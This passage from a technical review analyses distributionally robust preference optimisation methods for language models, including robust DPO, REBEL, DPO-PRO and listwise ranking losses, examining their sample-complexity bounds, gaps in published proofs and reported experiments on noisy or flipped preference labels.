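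Part of that advantage disappears because a squared error can be much larger than a logistic loss. Sahu and Wells bound the prediction error by $A=8\beta B+2F$, where $F$ limits the weights of a linear reward function, so the loss can reach $A^2$. Their slow-rate proof has the same structure as the robust DPO proof, with the missing uniformity argument supplied. It divides the largest loss by the curvature. If scores can differ by as much as the policy can represent, this ratio is about 3 times smaller for REBEL than for DPO at $\beta B=1$, and 83 times smaller at $\beta B=2$.

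For a Wasserstein ball, the resulting slow-rate bound on the squared parameter error is of order

$$\frac{A^2}{\beta^2\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}},$$

leaving out smaller logarithmic terms. For chi-squared, $A^2+A^4/\alpha_{\min}$ takes the place of $A^2$, and for KL, $\alpha_{\max}e^{A^2/\alpha_{\min}}$ does.

### What n counts

In these theorems, $n$ is the number of response pairs that the policy generates and the reward function scores in each round, so a run of $T$ rounds uses $nT$ pairs. If the reward function is a trained model, increasing $n$ takes more computing time but no human labelling.

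The bounds don't include the human comparisons used to learn the reward function. Suppose the policy and the reward function use the same features, and ω is the vector of true reward weights. Without robustness, one round would ideally move the policy parameters from $\theta_t$ to $\theta_t+\omega/\beta$. A reward model with weights $\hat\omega$ shifts this target by $\|\hat\omega-\omega\|/\beta$, however many pairs it scores. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.05 in the weights shifts the target by 0.5 in the same direction every round, so the errors add up. Only more or better human comparisons would reduce them.

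A deterministic reward function can even make the statistical problem trivial. If its scores are exactly linear in the policy's features, d pairs with linearly independent feature differences determine the update. This can't happen in ordinary DPO, because each label is random. Comparing n in the two kinds of theorem is therefore a poor way to judge which method needs more human labour.

The guarantee also applies to each round separately. With high probability, every round's update is close to the robust minimiser for that round, which depends on the policy that generated the pairs. Sahu and Wells do not combine these per-round guarantees into a bound on the final policy. Gao and colleagues do analyse how well ordinary REBEL's policies perform, under a coverage condition. They conjecture that such a condition is unavoidable when general preferences replace numerical rewards.

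### The two fast-rate theorems

For a Wasserstein ball, the fast-rate theorem of Sahu and Wells bounds the squared parameter error by a constant times

$$\frac{A^2}{\beta^2\lambda^2}\cdot\frac{d\,\big(\log(2dT/\delta)+c_\alpha\big)}{n},$$

where $c_\alpha$ depends on how the worst case changes with the dual variable α. For a KL ball the bound is a constant times

$$\frac{C_{\text{KL}}}{\beta^2\lambda}\cdot\frac{d\log n+\log(T/\delta)}{n}.$$

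Both theorems keep the assumptions of the slow-rate theorems and add several more:

| Condition | Wasserstein | KL |
|---|---|---|
| Best α | At most a fixed maximum | Between a positive minimum and a maximum |
| Measurable selection | Required | Not required |
| Entropy condition | Required | Not required |
| Noise floor | Not required | Required |
| Smallest batch | Order $\log(dT/\delta)/\lambda$ | None stated |

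Measurable selection is the technical requirement that each pair has a worst nearby pair and that the rule for picking it is regular enough for averages over the picks to exist. Sahu and Wells show that both hold under mild conditions on the space of pairs and on the loss.

The entropy condition is harder to satisfy. It requires that when α changes, the gradient of the loss at the worst nearby pair changes by at most a constant times a power of the change in α. Sahu and Wells require this bound to hold on average under every probability distribution, including one that puts all its weight on a single pair. Suppose that pair has a loss of 0.1 and a neighbour at distance 1 has a loss of 0.5. With a penalty of α per unit of distance, the worst pair switches from the neighbour to the original pair as α rises past 0.4. The gradient jumps there, so the condition fails. Because text is discrete,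 every change of worst neighbour causes a jump like this. A weaker condition could probably handle such simple switches, since a single threshold on a line is easy to control statistically.

### The Wasserstein proof and two gaps in it

The slow-rate proofs lose a square root by bounding the loss at two parameter vectors separately. The Wasserstein fast-rate proof works with the gradient instead. If the sample robust loss curves upwards by at least μ in every direction, its minimiser satisfies

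$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\rho\|\;\le\;\frac1\mu\,\|\hat g\|,$$

where $\hat g$ is the gradient of the sample robust loss at $\theta_\rho$. It remains to show that $\hat g$ is small.

Let $\hat\alpha$ be the best dual variable in the sample. The gradient $\hat g$ is the average over the n pairs of the loss gradient, evaluated at the point to which the worst case moves each pair when the dual variable is $\hat\alpha$. The terms are still dependent, which blocked this argument for robust DPO, but with $\theta_\rho$ fixed they depend on each other only through $\hat\alpha$. Sahu and Wells therefore bound the sampling error for all values of α at once, where α ranges over an interval rather than d dimensions. The gradient error is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, and squaring it gives the rate d/n.

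The argument has gaps at its beginning and end. To establish the curvature μ, Sahu and Wells maximise over the ball around the sample, but they maximise the ordinary sample loss, which does not depend on the distribution chosen. The lemma therefore proves that the ordinary sample loss is curved, but the next step requires the robust loss to be curved. For the Wasserstein distance of order 2, with Euclidean distances between feature differences, this gap can be repaired as long as ρ is below $\sqrt{\hat\lambda}$, where $\hat\lambda$ is the sample's own coverage.

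The other gap concerns α. Let $\hat G(\alpha)$ be the average gradient in the sample at price α, with θ held at $\theta_\rho$, and let $G(\alpha)$ be its population counterpart. When the robust minimiser lies inside the norm limit, $G(\alpha^*)=0$ at the population's best dual variable $\alpha^*$. Therefore

$$\hat g=\big[\hat G(\hat\alpha)-G(\hat\alpha)\big]+\big[G(\hat\alpha)-G(\alpha^*)\big].$$

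The uniform bound controls the sampling error in the first bracket. The proof omits the second bracket, which arises because the sample and the population generally have different optimal dual variables. If $\hat\alpha$ is within order $n^{-1/2}$ of $\alpha^*$ and the gradient changes in proportion to α, the missing term is also of order $n^{-1/2}$, and the fast rate still holds. However, the entropy condition allows the gradient to change in proportion to the square root of the change in α. The missing term can then be of order $n^{-1/4}$, which would restore the slow rate. The theorem needs a further condition that keeps $\hat\alpha$ close to $\alpha^*$.

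Even without these gaps, the bound is loose. With β = 0.1, $B=1$, λ = 0.01 and d = 100, as in the robust DPO example, and scores that differ by at most 0.4, $A=1.2$. For ten rounds and δ = 0.05, with the unstated constant set to one and $c_\alpha$ ignored, the bound falls below the trivial value of 4 at about 380 million pairs. Ordinary least squares typically reaches that error with about 10,000 pairs if the noise in the scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 and every direction has coverage 0.01.

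### The KL proof and the noise floor

For KL, Sahu and Wells first bound the excess robust loss and then convert this into a bound on parameter error, as in the slow-rate proof. They get a tighter bound on the loss by localisation, which uses the fact that two nearby parameter vectors have nearly the same loss on every pair.

Fix α and let $x$ be the amount by which the population average of $e^{\ell/\alpha}$ at $\hat\theta$ exceeds its minimum. Curvature makes the squared distance between $\hat\theta$ and the minimiser at most proportional to $x$. Since $e^{\ell/\alpha}$ changes at a limited rate with θ, the variance of the difference between its values at the two vectors is at most $cx$ for some constant $c$. The sampling error of that difference is then of order $\sqrt{cx\,d/n}$, ignoring logarithms. As $\hat\theta$ does at least as well as the minimiser in the sample,

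$$x\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\frac{c\,x\,d}{n}}\qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad x\;\lesssim\;\frac{c\,d}{n}.$$

The closer $\hat\theta$ is to the best θ, the less effect sampling error can have. The full proof shows this for all θ and α at once using local Rademacher complexity, which is computed only over functions near the best one.

Unlike the Wasserstein proof, this one also accounts for the difference between $\hat\alpha$ and $\alpha^*$. The second derivative of the KL dual with respect to α is

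$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}_Q(\ell)}{\alpha^3},$$

where $Q$ is the distribution that weights pairs in proportion to $e^{\ell/\alpha}$. If the losses vary under $Q$, the dual has a well-defined minimum in α, and a small error in α costs only its square. Sahu and Wells guarantee the variation with a noise floor. Beyond the zero-average noise $\xi$ that they already assume in the score differences, they require $\xi$ to be bounded, its cube to average to zero, and the variance of $\xi^2$ for a given pair of responses to be at least a positive constant.

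Sahu and Wells describe this noise model as general enough to include reward model scores. But a reward model normally returns the same score each time for the same text, so the variance of $\xi^2$ is zero once the prompt and the two responses are fixed. The variance floor is suitable for scores from human raters or from a judge with random variation, but it excludes deterministic reward models, including the kind Sahu and Wells use in their experiments. A weaker assumption would be enough in many of these cases, because the dual requires only that losses differ across pairs, which happens when the fit is imperfect.

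### How large the KL constant gets

The constant $C_{\text{KL}}$ has two parts. The part for the sampling error is

$$e^{2A^2/\alpha_{\min}}\left(1+\frac{A^4}{\alpha_{\min}}\right),$$

and the part for the error in α also contains the exponential, divided by the noise floor. In the example above, the largest loss is $A^2=1.44$. If the best α can be as low as 0.1, the exponential alone is about 3 trillion. With the unstated constant again set to one, the sampling part of the bound then falls below 4 only at about 840 quintillion pairs.

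Much of this requirement comes from a loose value of $A$. Sahu and Wells bound each log-probability ratio separately, although the normalising terms cancel between the two responses. Allowing for the cancellation gives $A=4\beta B+2F$, or 0.8 in the example, and reduces the requirement by a factor of about 60 million, to 14 trillion pairs. However, $C_{\text{KL}}$ omits a factor of $1/\lambda$ that appears in the constant $c$ in the localised argument. Restoring it makes the required $n$ grow as $1/\lambda^2$, as in the Wasserstein theorem, and multiplies $n$ by 100 here.

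A minimum of 0.1 for α is not extreme. For small radii, the best α is roughly the standard deviation of the losses divided by $\sqrt{2\rho}$, so it is about 0.1 when ρ = 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.06. A policy that fits the scores better has smaller and more uniform losses, so its best α is lower and the guarantee is weaker. When the fit is perfect, every loss is zero, so the best α is also zero and the theorem no longer applies.

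The fast-rate theorem doesn't reduce the exponential factor either. In the slow-rate theorem, $e^{A^2/\alpha_{\min}}$ multiplies a bound of order $1/\sqrt n$, so solving for n squares this factor. The fast-rate bound already contains the squared factor. The required n is therefore proportional to $e^{2A^2/\alpha_{\min}}$ in both theorems, but the fast-rate theorem improves how n depends on ε.

### Does the fast rate extend to robust DPO?

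In their appendices, Sahu and Wells prove fast rates for robust REBEL with Wasserstein and KL balls, but not for DPO. Their introduction lists fast rates for the Wasserstein and KL versions of DPO among the results, as a product of "the same machinery". Later, however, they write only that the analysis "should also go through" if one can verify strong convexity and the covering conditions, and in the conclusion they call the extension a conjecture. For chi-squared balls, they prove only the slow rate, even for REBEL.

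For KL balls, most of the proof does carry over. The DPO loss for log-linear policies has the bounds and the curvature that the localised argument needs, with γ back in the constants. The noise floor needs more care. Suppose the policy implies a reward gap of $s$ between two responses, and a share $p$ of raters prefers the first. The loss takes one value if the rater chooses the first response and another if not, and the two values differ by exactly $|s|$. For this pair, the variance of the loss is therefore

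$$p(1-p)\,s^2 .$$

Random votes add noise that deterministic scores lack. With 83 per cent agreement and a gap of 1.6, the variance of the loss is 0.36. But the variance is zero at the reference policy, so no positive lower bound can hold for all θ. A proof for robust DPO would need such a bound only near the robust minimiser, at radii where that minimiser is not the reference policy.

For a fixed nominal distribution, one can go further. Treat the KL dual as a function of θ and α together and move from its minimum in the direction $w$ in θ and $c$ in α. Its second derivative along that direction is

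$$w^\top\,\mathbb{E}_Q\big[\nabla^2_\theta\ell\big]\,w\;+\;\frac1\alpha\operatorname{Var}_Q\!\left(w^\top\nabla_\theta\ell-\frac{c\,\ell}{\alpha}\right).$$

Coverage makes the first term positive unless $w=0$. When $w=0$, the second term equals $c^2\operatorname{Var}_Q(\ell)/\alpha^3$, which is positive unless all comparisons have the same loss. Except in that case, the dual curves upwards in every direction. Standard large-sample theory then gives a parameter error of order $n^{-1/2}$ for KL-robust DPO if the best $\alpha$ is positive and the robust minimiser lies inside the norm limit. For chi-squared balls, the limit theorem of Duchi and Namkoong gives the same rate under its own conditions.

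So for problems of this kind, robust DPO eventually learns faster than the $n^{-1/4}$ bound of Xu and colleagues, which is slower because of how they proved it. If the best α is close to zero, though, the faster rate may appear only after a very large number of comparisons.

### Is the rate optimal, and is robustness free?

Sahu and Wells call their fast rates minimax optimal, which would mean that no method can achieve a better rate across all the problems their assumptions allow. Showing this requires a lower bound, which their paper does not prove. A short argument supplies one for KL balls. Suppose the policy can fit the true score differences exactly, and positive and negative noise of the same size are equally likely. Let $m$ be the policy's error on the true difference for some pair. For any $\alpha$, the average of $e^{(m-\xi)^2/\alpha}$ over the noise $\xi$ is a convex function of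 $m$ with the same value at $m$ and $-m$, so it is lowest at $m=0$. This holds for every pair, so the robust minimiser is the ordinary least-squares solution, whatever the radius.

Any method that finds the robust minimiser thus also solves ordinary linear regression on these problems. If the noise has standard deviation $\tau$ and a smooth distribution, and every feature direction has coverage λ, no method can guarantee a squared error below the order of

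$$\frac{\tau^2 d}{\beta^2\lambda n}.$$

The rate d/n is therefore the best possible for fixed λ, so "minimax optimal" is correct for the exponent of n. It is not established for the constants, because the lower bound contains neither the exponential nor the second factor of 1/λ. The Wasserstein theorem also has an unnecessary factor of d. Its proof bounds the gradient error one feature at a time and sums the results, but the whole gradient has bounded norm, so a vector version of Hoeffding's inequality gives the same rate without that factor.

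The same example shows that robust training can need more data than ordinary training. Both methods now estimate the same parameters, so their errors are directly comparable. Ordinary least squares weights every pair equally, while KL-robust training weights each pair in proportion to $e^{\xi^2/\alpha}$ near the solution, which favours the pairs with the noisiest scores. For normally distributed noise cut off at four standard deviations, robust training with ρ = 0.05 needs about 37 per cent more pairs than ordinary training to reach the same accuracy in large samples. With ρ = 0.2 it needs about three times as many. Without the cut-off, a case the theorem excludes by assuming bounded noise, robust training loses the 1/n rate at radii above 0.153.

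In this example, robust REBEL needs more data than ordinary REBEL to find the same parameters. It can improve on ordinary REBEL only where the example's assumptions fail, for instance when the policy cannot represent the rewards exactly, so that fitting some pairs well means fitting others worse. The two methods then have different targets, so comparing sample sizes is not enough to tell which is better.

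The theory of how many extra samples robustness requires is more developed in reinforcement learning. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Shi and colleagues study an agent that can draw samples from a simulator of its nominal environment and must perform well in every environment within a given distance. Up to logarithmic factors, the robust problem never needs more samples than the ordinary one when distance is measured by total variation, but it can need far more when distance is measured by chi-squared divergence. Both sample requirements grow as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so comparing exponents would not reveal this difference.

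Those results concern the value of a policy over many steps, with a separate shift allowed at each step, so their formulas do not transfer to the parameter error in preference optimisation. They do show that robust training can need more data than ordinary training even when the exponents match, because the factors that depend on the radius and the choice of distance can be larger.

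## What changes when only the labels, rewards or preference probabilities are uncertain?

The ambiguity sets discussed so far contain distributions over whole comparisons, so their worst case can change which prompts are common, which responses appear and how raters judge them. Other methods let the worst case change only the labels, the rewards or the preference probabilities. A set restricted to labels cannot raise the share of medical questions from 1 to 21 per cent, as a total variation ball of radius 0.2 can. It gives no protection against new prompts, but its worst case is often much easier to compute.

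More data makes such a set smaller if the developer drew it to cover sampling error, but not if the developer drew it to cover disagreement between raters and users. Suppose m raters vote on the same two responses and a share q prefers the first. Sampling error makes the chi-squared divergence between the true share and q about 1/m on average, and for large m a set of radius 3.84/m contains the true share about 95 per cent of the time. This set shrinks to a point as votes accumulate. In the invented case where 83 per cent of raters and 23 per cent of users prefer the thorough response, the divergence between those two shares is 2.55 however many raters vote.

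### A worst-case label for each pair

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that robust training should focus on the labels. They reason that uncertainty about prompts and responses shrinks as a developer collects more data, while uncertainty about preferences persists because judges make mistakes and people are inconsistent or change their minds. This is only partly right, because repeated votes on a pair remove sampling error, and prompts can change after release no matter how many the developer has collected.

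Their method, DPO-PRO, leaves prompts and responses alone and puts a separate chi-squared ball around each pair's preference share q. Let s be the reward gap that the policy implies between the two responses. The worst case moves the share against the policy's own preference, as far as the ball allows:

$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } s>0,\\ \min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } s<0.\end{cases}$$

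Since the DPO losses for the two possible labels differ by |s|, the robust loss is the ordinary expected loss plus the following penalty, unless $\hat p$ reaches 0 or 1:

$$\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|s| .$$

This penalises confident predictions most where raters are most divided. With q = 0.83 and ρ = 0.1, a policy free to fit the pair predicts 0.71 instead of 0.83, and its reward gap falls from 1.6 to 0.9. If q is between about 0.35 and 0.65, the policy favours neither response.

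The correction needs q, the share of raters who prefer the first response, which most preference datasets do not contain. A developer can estimate it by averaging several raters' votes, querying a language model judge repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. With a single label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the penalty is zero, and DPO-PRO is identical to ordinary DPO. The method also treats a pair as certain when its few raters all agree. If 83 per cent of all raters prefer the first response, three raters will be unanimous 58 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues suggest replacing labels of 0 and 1 with values slightly inside that range, which restores a penalty of the same strength for every pair.

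They prove no bound on the number of comparisons. One follows quickly, though, because each comparison has its own worst case. Without a shared dual variable α, the terms of the gradient are independent, so the gradient argument for ordinary DPO applies again. Let $\bar g$ be the gradient of the sample robust loss at the robust minimiser, assumed to lie inside the norm limit. For a log-linear policy and a dataset with coverage λ,

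$$\|\hat\theta-\theta_\rho\|\;\le\;\frac{\|\bar g\|}{\gamma\lambda},$$

and $\bar g$ is an average of n independent vectors that have mean zero and length at most 2β. (Where a reward gap is exactly zero, a suitable subgradient takes the place of the gradient.) The parameter error therefore falls as $n^{-1/2}$. Coverage has to hold only for the comparisons as collected, because the worst case cannot remove any of them, so there is no radius at which it fails.

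With β = 0.1, $B=1$ and λ = 0.01, this bound needs about 200 million comparisons to improve on the trivial bound at 95 per cent confidence. The Wasserstein theorem of Xu and colleagues, as printed, needs 2.7 billion, but it protects against more kinds of shift.

### Flipped labels in experiments

Kim and colleagues compare DPO-PRO with Dr. DPO, the method that *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* introduced for noisy preference pairs. They describe Dr. DPO as using a KL ball around the whole data distribution and write its loss as

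$$\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\ell/\alpha}$$

with α fixed in advance. This is the KL dual without the term αρ, so the developer chooses α instead of a radius, and the radius that corresponds to it changes during training. In this form the loss gives mislabelled comparisons more weight, because a policy that has learned the right preference has a high loss on them. With α = 1 and a predicted share of 83 per cent, a label for the less popular response counts almost five times as much as one for the other. Reversing both signs, to $-\alpha\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\ell/\alpha}$, would discount suspicious labels, but that formula gives a best case over nearby distributions.

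The experiment used UltraFeedback, a public set of prompts with several responses each, and Phi-3-mini, a small language model. A reward model supplied the true preference shares, and the training shares were mixtures in which a given fraction of labels had been reversed. The scores are the percentage of prompts on which the reward model preferred the trained model's response to the dataset's preferred one:

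| Method | No flips | 30% flipped | 60% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 21.4 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 | 27.8 | 22.0 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 | 27.0 | 24.1 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO gets better reward-model scores than the other methods at every noise level, but in their figures both DPO and Dr. DPO do better at 30 per cent noise. DPO-PRO's win at 60 per cent is also hard to interpret. When 60 per cent of labels are reversed, a response that 90 per cent of raters prefer appears to have only 42 per cent support, so ordinary training learns the wrong preference. A method that learns less from the labels will then look better, whether or not it has identified the right response.

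The second test used a task from a health programme in India, in which the non-profit ARMMAN phones mothers with preventive care messages. A language model had to turn instructions such as prioritising young, low-income mothers into reward functions for scheduling service calls. With clean labels, DPO won 55.0 per cent of comparisons and DPO-PRO won 35.3 per cent. With 30 per cent of labels flipped, DPO won 45.0 per cent and DPO-PRO won 63.9 per cent. Nothing in the method explains why DPO-PRO should do so much better with flipped labels than with clean ones, and the scores have no margins of error.

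The shares in this test came from asking a language model judge about each pair ten times. Ten answers leave a sampling error of up to about 0.38 in chi-squared terms, more than the experiment's radius of 0.1. More queries would reduce that error but not any difference between the judge and the health workers. The published version, *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2026), adds that DPO-PRO performs about as well as an earlier approach in which the model reflects on and revises its reward functions, with much less computation per use.

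### When the flip rate is known

Random flips always pull the preference share towards one half. If 83 per cent of raters truly prefer a response and 30 per cent of labels are flipped, the observed share is 63 per cent. DPO-PRO's worst case moves the share even closer to one half, and so further from the true 83 per cent. At ρ = 0.1 the policy learns no preference.

An older approach undoes the flips instead. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, in *Provably Robust DPO* (2024), assumed that labels flip at a known rate and corrected the DPO loss for it. The standard correction of this kind is easy to check. Write η for the flip rate, $\ell(c)$ for the loss with the recorded label and $\ell(-c)$ for the loss with the opposite one. The corrected loss

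$$\tilde\ell=\frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(c)-\eta\,\ell(-c)}{1-2\eta}$$

has the same average over random flips as the ordinary loss on the clean label. In the example it recovers the 83 per cent exactly, given enough data. The cost is extra variation. The corrected losses for the two labels differ by $|s|/(1-2\eta)$ instead of |s|, so the required number of comparisons grows roughly as $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. That is a factor of about 3 at a flip rate of 0.2, and 25 at 0.4.

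When some preference labels are flipped, more data removes the uncertainty as long as the assumed flip rate is right. If a developer assumes 20 per cent when the true rate is 30, the estimated preference probability will converge on 72 per cent instead of 83, and more data won't correct the error.

Ordinary training can also tolerate random flips without correction if the goal is only to rank responses correctly. When η is below one half, flips shrink the majority preference but do not reverse it. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) bounds the share of new, correctly labelled pairs that a model misranks when its training labels are flipped, for DPO and two related methods. The analysis assumes that each prompt has one of two opposite preferences between the same two response tokens, that the prompts' features cluster around one of two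 directions on a sphere, and that training stops after a limited number of steps.

Let κ measure how tightly the features cluster, scaled by the dimension d. With n comparisons and clusters far enough apart, the error is at most a constant times $e^{-d\kappa^2/(5(2+\kappa))}$ with probability at least $1-4/n-8/(n^2d^2)$, provided that

$$\eta\;\le\;\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\kappa}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{\log n}{n}}\right).$$

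For loosely clustered features, n must therefore grow at least as fast as $1/(\kappa^2(1-2\eta)^2)$, up to logarithmic factors, which is the same dependence on the flip rate as for the corrected loss. The setting is much simpler than language generation, but Im and Li see a similar pattern when they fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements. The model stays accurate up to a higher flip rate on the set whose two classes its features separate more clearly.

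The theorem holds without an ambiguity set because random flips do not systematically favour one response. If raters consistently reward length, their errors all favour the longer response, and neither the theorem nor the flip-rate correction applies.

### Why sorting finds the worst ranking

Some datasets rank several responses to a prompt instead of comparing two. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: the rater picks the best response from the list, then the best of those left, and so on. If the policy gives K responses scores $g_1,\dots,g_K$, the loss for a ranking σ is

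$$\ell(\sigma)=-\sum_{i=1}^K g_{\sigma_i}+\sum_{i=1}^K\log\sum_{j=i}^K e^{g_{\sigma_j}} .$$

The ambiguity set for each list is a total variation ball around the observed ranking σ*. A distribution that gives σ* probability $1-t$ lies at distance t, so the worst case moves probability ρ to the ranking with the highest loss:

$$\ell_{\text{rob}}=(1-\rho)\,\ell(\sigma^*)+\rho\,\max_\sigma \ell(\sigma).$$

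Sorting the responses by score from lowest to highest gives the worst ranking, so there is no need to search all the possible rankings, which number more than 3.6 million for ten responses. If a higher-scoring response stands immediately before a lower-scoring one, swapping the two raises the loss. The first sum in the loss does not depend on the order, and in the second sum only the term that starts at the later of the two positions changes. That term contained the lower score before the swap and contains the higher one afterwards, so it increases. Repeating such swaps turns any ranking into the ascending order without ever lowering the loss.

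For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.72 if the raters agree with the policy's order and 3.72 if they reverse it. A radius of 0.05 raises the loss to 0.87 when they agree. The correction is zero for any list whose observed ranking is the exact reverse of the policy's.

Wu and colleagues prove that training brings the expected excess robust loss below ε after order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ draws of lists. The proof relies on convexity. For a log-linear policy each score is linear in θ up to a term that cancels, so every ranking's loss is convex, and so is the maximum over rankings. With features of length at most one, each step's subgradient $g_t$ has length at most 2K plus sampling noise. A training step of size $a$, followed by projection onto the allowed parameters, satisfies

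$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_\rho\|^2\;\le\;\|\theta_t-\theta_\rho\|^2-2a\,g_t^\top(\theta_t-\theta_\rho)+a^2\|g_t\|^2 .$$

By convexity, the middle term lowers the expected squared distance by at least $2a$ times the current excess robust loss. Adding up T steps cancels the intermediate distances and limits the total excess loss. With the best step size, the average of the parameters over all steps has an expected excess robust loss of at most

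$$\frac{2B\sqrt{4K^2+\tau^2/b}}{\sqrt T},$$

where b is the number of lists per step and τ² limits the variance of the subgradient. With K = 4, $B=1$ and negligible noise, an excess loss of 0.1 takes 25,600 steps.

Wu and colleagues define the objective as an average over a fixed dataset, so what they call a sample complexity counts draws from lists that the developer already has. The theorem therefore measures how long training takes and does not limit the difference between the dataset and the population. If training instead uses each list only once, as a fresh draw from the population, the same proof bounds the population's excess robust loss, but each draw then requires a new list.

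Mandal and colleagues need order $\varepsilon^{-4}$ comparisons for robust DPO because only large minibatches keep the bias in their worst-case estimates low. When only the rankings are uncertain, the worst ranking can be found for each list separately, so a minibatch of one is enough. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the exponents are for different robust problems. Faster rates should be possible, because every ranking begins with the same choice from the whole list. If the feature differences within lists cover all directions, this choice alone is enough to give curvature to the robust loss, and standard results for such losses require only order $1/\varepsilon$ draws.

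Wu and colleagues corrupted rankings of four UltraFeedback responses and measured agreement with the original order by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse. When a lower-ranked response moved to the top of every training list, Qwen3-8B scored 0.103 with the ordinary ranking loss, 0.146 with ρ = 0.05 and 0.076 with ρ = 0.1. On clean data the three scores were 0.362, 0.347 and 0.340. The guarantee does not cover this corruption, because every label is wrong and the set allows only a 5 or 10 per cent chance of error.

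In a second experiment, the policy generated its own responses and a reward model ranked them. Qwen3-8B, trained on four responses with a radius of ρ = 0.05, produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's on 28.9 per cent of prompts, up from 23.8 per cent without the correction. With two responses and the same radius, the figure was 27.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the correction rather than the longer lists.

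### Confidence sets for rewards

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, build a set that does shrink with data. For one prompt they draw a graph with the possible responses as points, and label each line with $N_{ij}$, the number of times raters compared responses i and j. The graph's Laplacian matrix $L$ adds up squared differences over all comparisons:

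$$v^\top Lv=\sum_{i<j}N_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2 .$$

Let $r$ be the true rewards of the K responses and $\hat r$ the maximum-likelihood estimate, both shifted to sum to zero. If the graph is connected and no reward exceeds $B$ in size, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$(\hat r-r)^\top L(\hat r-r)\;\le\;R,\qquad R=\frac{C}{\gamma_0^2}\Big(K+\log\frac1\delta\Big),$$

where γ₀ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over reward gaps up to $2B$. The set is an ellipsoid, narrow in directions that raters compared often. The paper is an extended abstract that only sketches the proof and does not specify the constant $C$.

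The uncertainty about a reward gap depends on the effective resistance between the two responses. Treat a line with N comparisons as a wire of resistance 1/N. Resistances along a chain add up, and parallel routes lower the total. Suppose raters compared A with B 100 times and B with C 4 times, but never A with C:

| Pair | Resistance | After 4 comparisons of A with C |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.010 | 0.010 |
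| B and C | 0.250 | 0.127 |
| A and C | 0.260 | 0.127 |

The estimated gap between A and C depends almost entirely on the 4 comparisons of B with C. Another thousand comparisons of A with B would lower the resistance between A and C only from 0.260 to 0.251, whereas 4 direct comparisons of A with C would halve it. When rewards are nearly equal, the standard error of a gap is roughly twice the square root of the resistance, so the standard error for A and C is about 1.0 at first and 0.7 after the direct comparisons.

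From the ellipsoid, Ahmed and colleagues derive a width for each response,

$$w_i=\sqrt{R\,(L^\dagger)_{ii}},$$

where $L^\dagger$ is the pseudo-inverse of $L$. They subtract this width from the estimated reward. The resulting policy is the ordinary DPO policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{-w_i/\beta}$ and then rescaled, so it needs no new training.

In the original graph, with $C=1$, $B=1$ and 95 per cent confidence, the widths are 4.2 for A, 4.0 for B and 7.8 for C. These are too large to narrow the range of rewards already known to lie between −1 and 1. With a hundred times as many comparisons of each pair, the widths fall to 0.42, 0.40 and 0.78. At β = 0.1, the difference between the widths for A and C would then reduce the odds of C against A by a factor of about 37.

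The theorem concerns the rewards, but it also implies a bound on the policy's value. If the true rewards lie within the widths $w_i$, the robust policy's KL-regularised value is at most $2\sum_i\pi^*(i)\,w_i$ below the best possible, where π* is the optimal policy. Reducing this gap below ε takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, and only the responses that the optimal policy uses need narrow widths.

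A language model can give an enormous number of responses to each prompt, but a dataset often compares just two of them, so the graph is disconnected and the theorem does not apply. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used an ambiguity score based on the DPO model's own probabilities for their language model test. Reweighting left the model's accuracy at ranking pairs unchanged at 58 per cent, although it raised the average log-probability gap from 22.0 to 23.1. The method had a larger effect in a small grid world twice as random as the one that supplied the data, where it earned 6.9 per cent more reward than DPO with 73 per cent fewer constraint violations.

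### Robust value and robust regret

Subtracting a width from every reward protects the policy's worst-case value. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) argue in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this can be too cautious, so they minimise the worst-case regret instead. Regret is how much better the best policy would have done under the same rewards.

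Users may value a response differently, so the true rewards form a distribution, and the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the learned reward model. Only the average reward of each response affects a policy's expected value. For each prompt, the set therefore reduces to all reward vectors within distance ρ of the learned vector $\hat r$. If distance is the sum of the absolute changes, the worst-case regret of a policy π is

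$$\rho+\max_i\big(\hat r_i-\rho\,\pi_i\big)-\sum_i\pi_i\hat r_i .$$

The worst case adds the entire ρ to one response, which has a high estimated reward but too little probability.

Take three responses with estimated rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, and let ρ = 0.5:

| Policy | Probabilities | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the highest estimate | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
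| Best worst-case value | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | 0.7, 0.3, 0 | 0.59 | 0.21 |

The policy with the best worst-case value splits its probability equally between the first two responses, regardless of which has the higher estimate. The regret-minimising policy still gives more probability to the response with the higher estimate. In a reinforcement learning experiment scored by a separate reward model, Wang and colleagues report a peak score of 1.43 for their method, 1.27 for GRPO, a standard training algorithm, and 0.79 for robust value.

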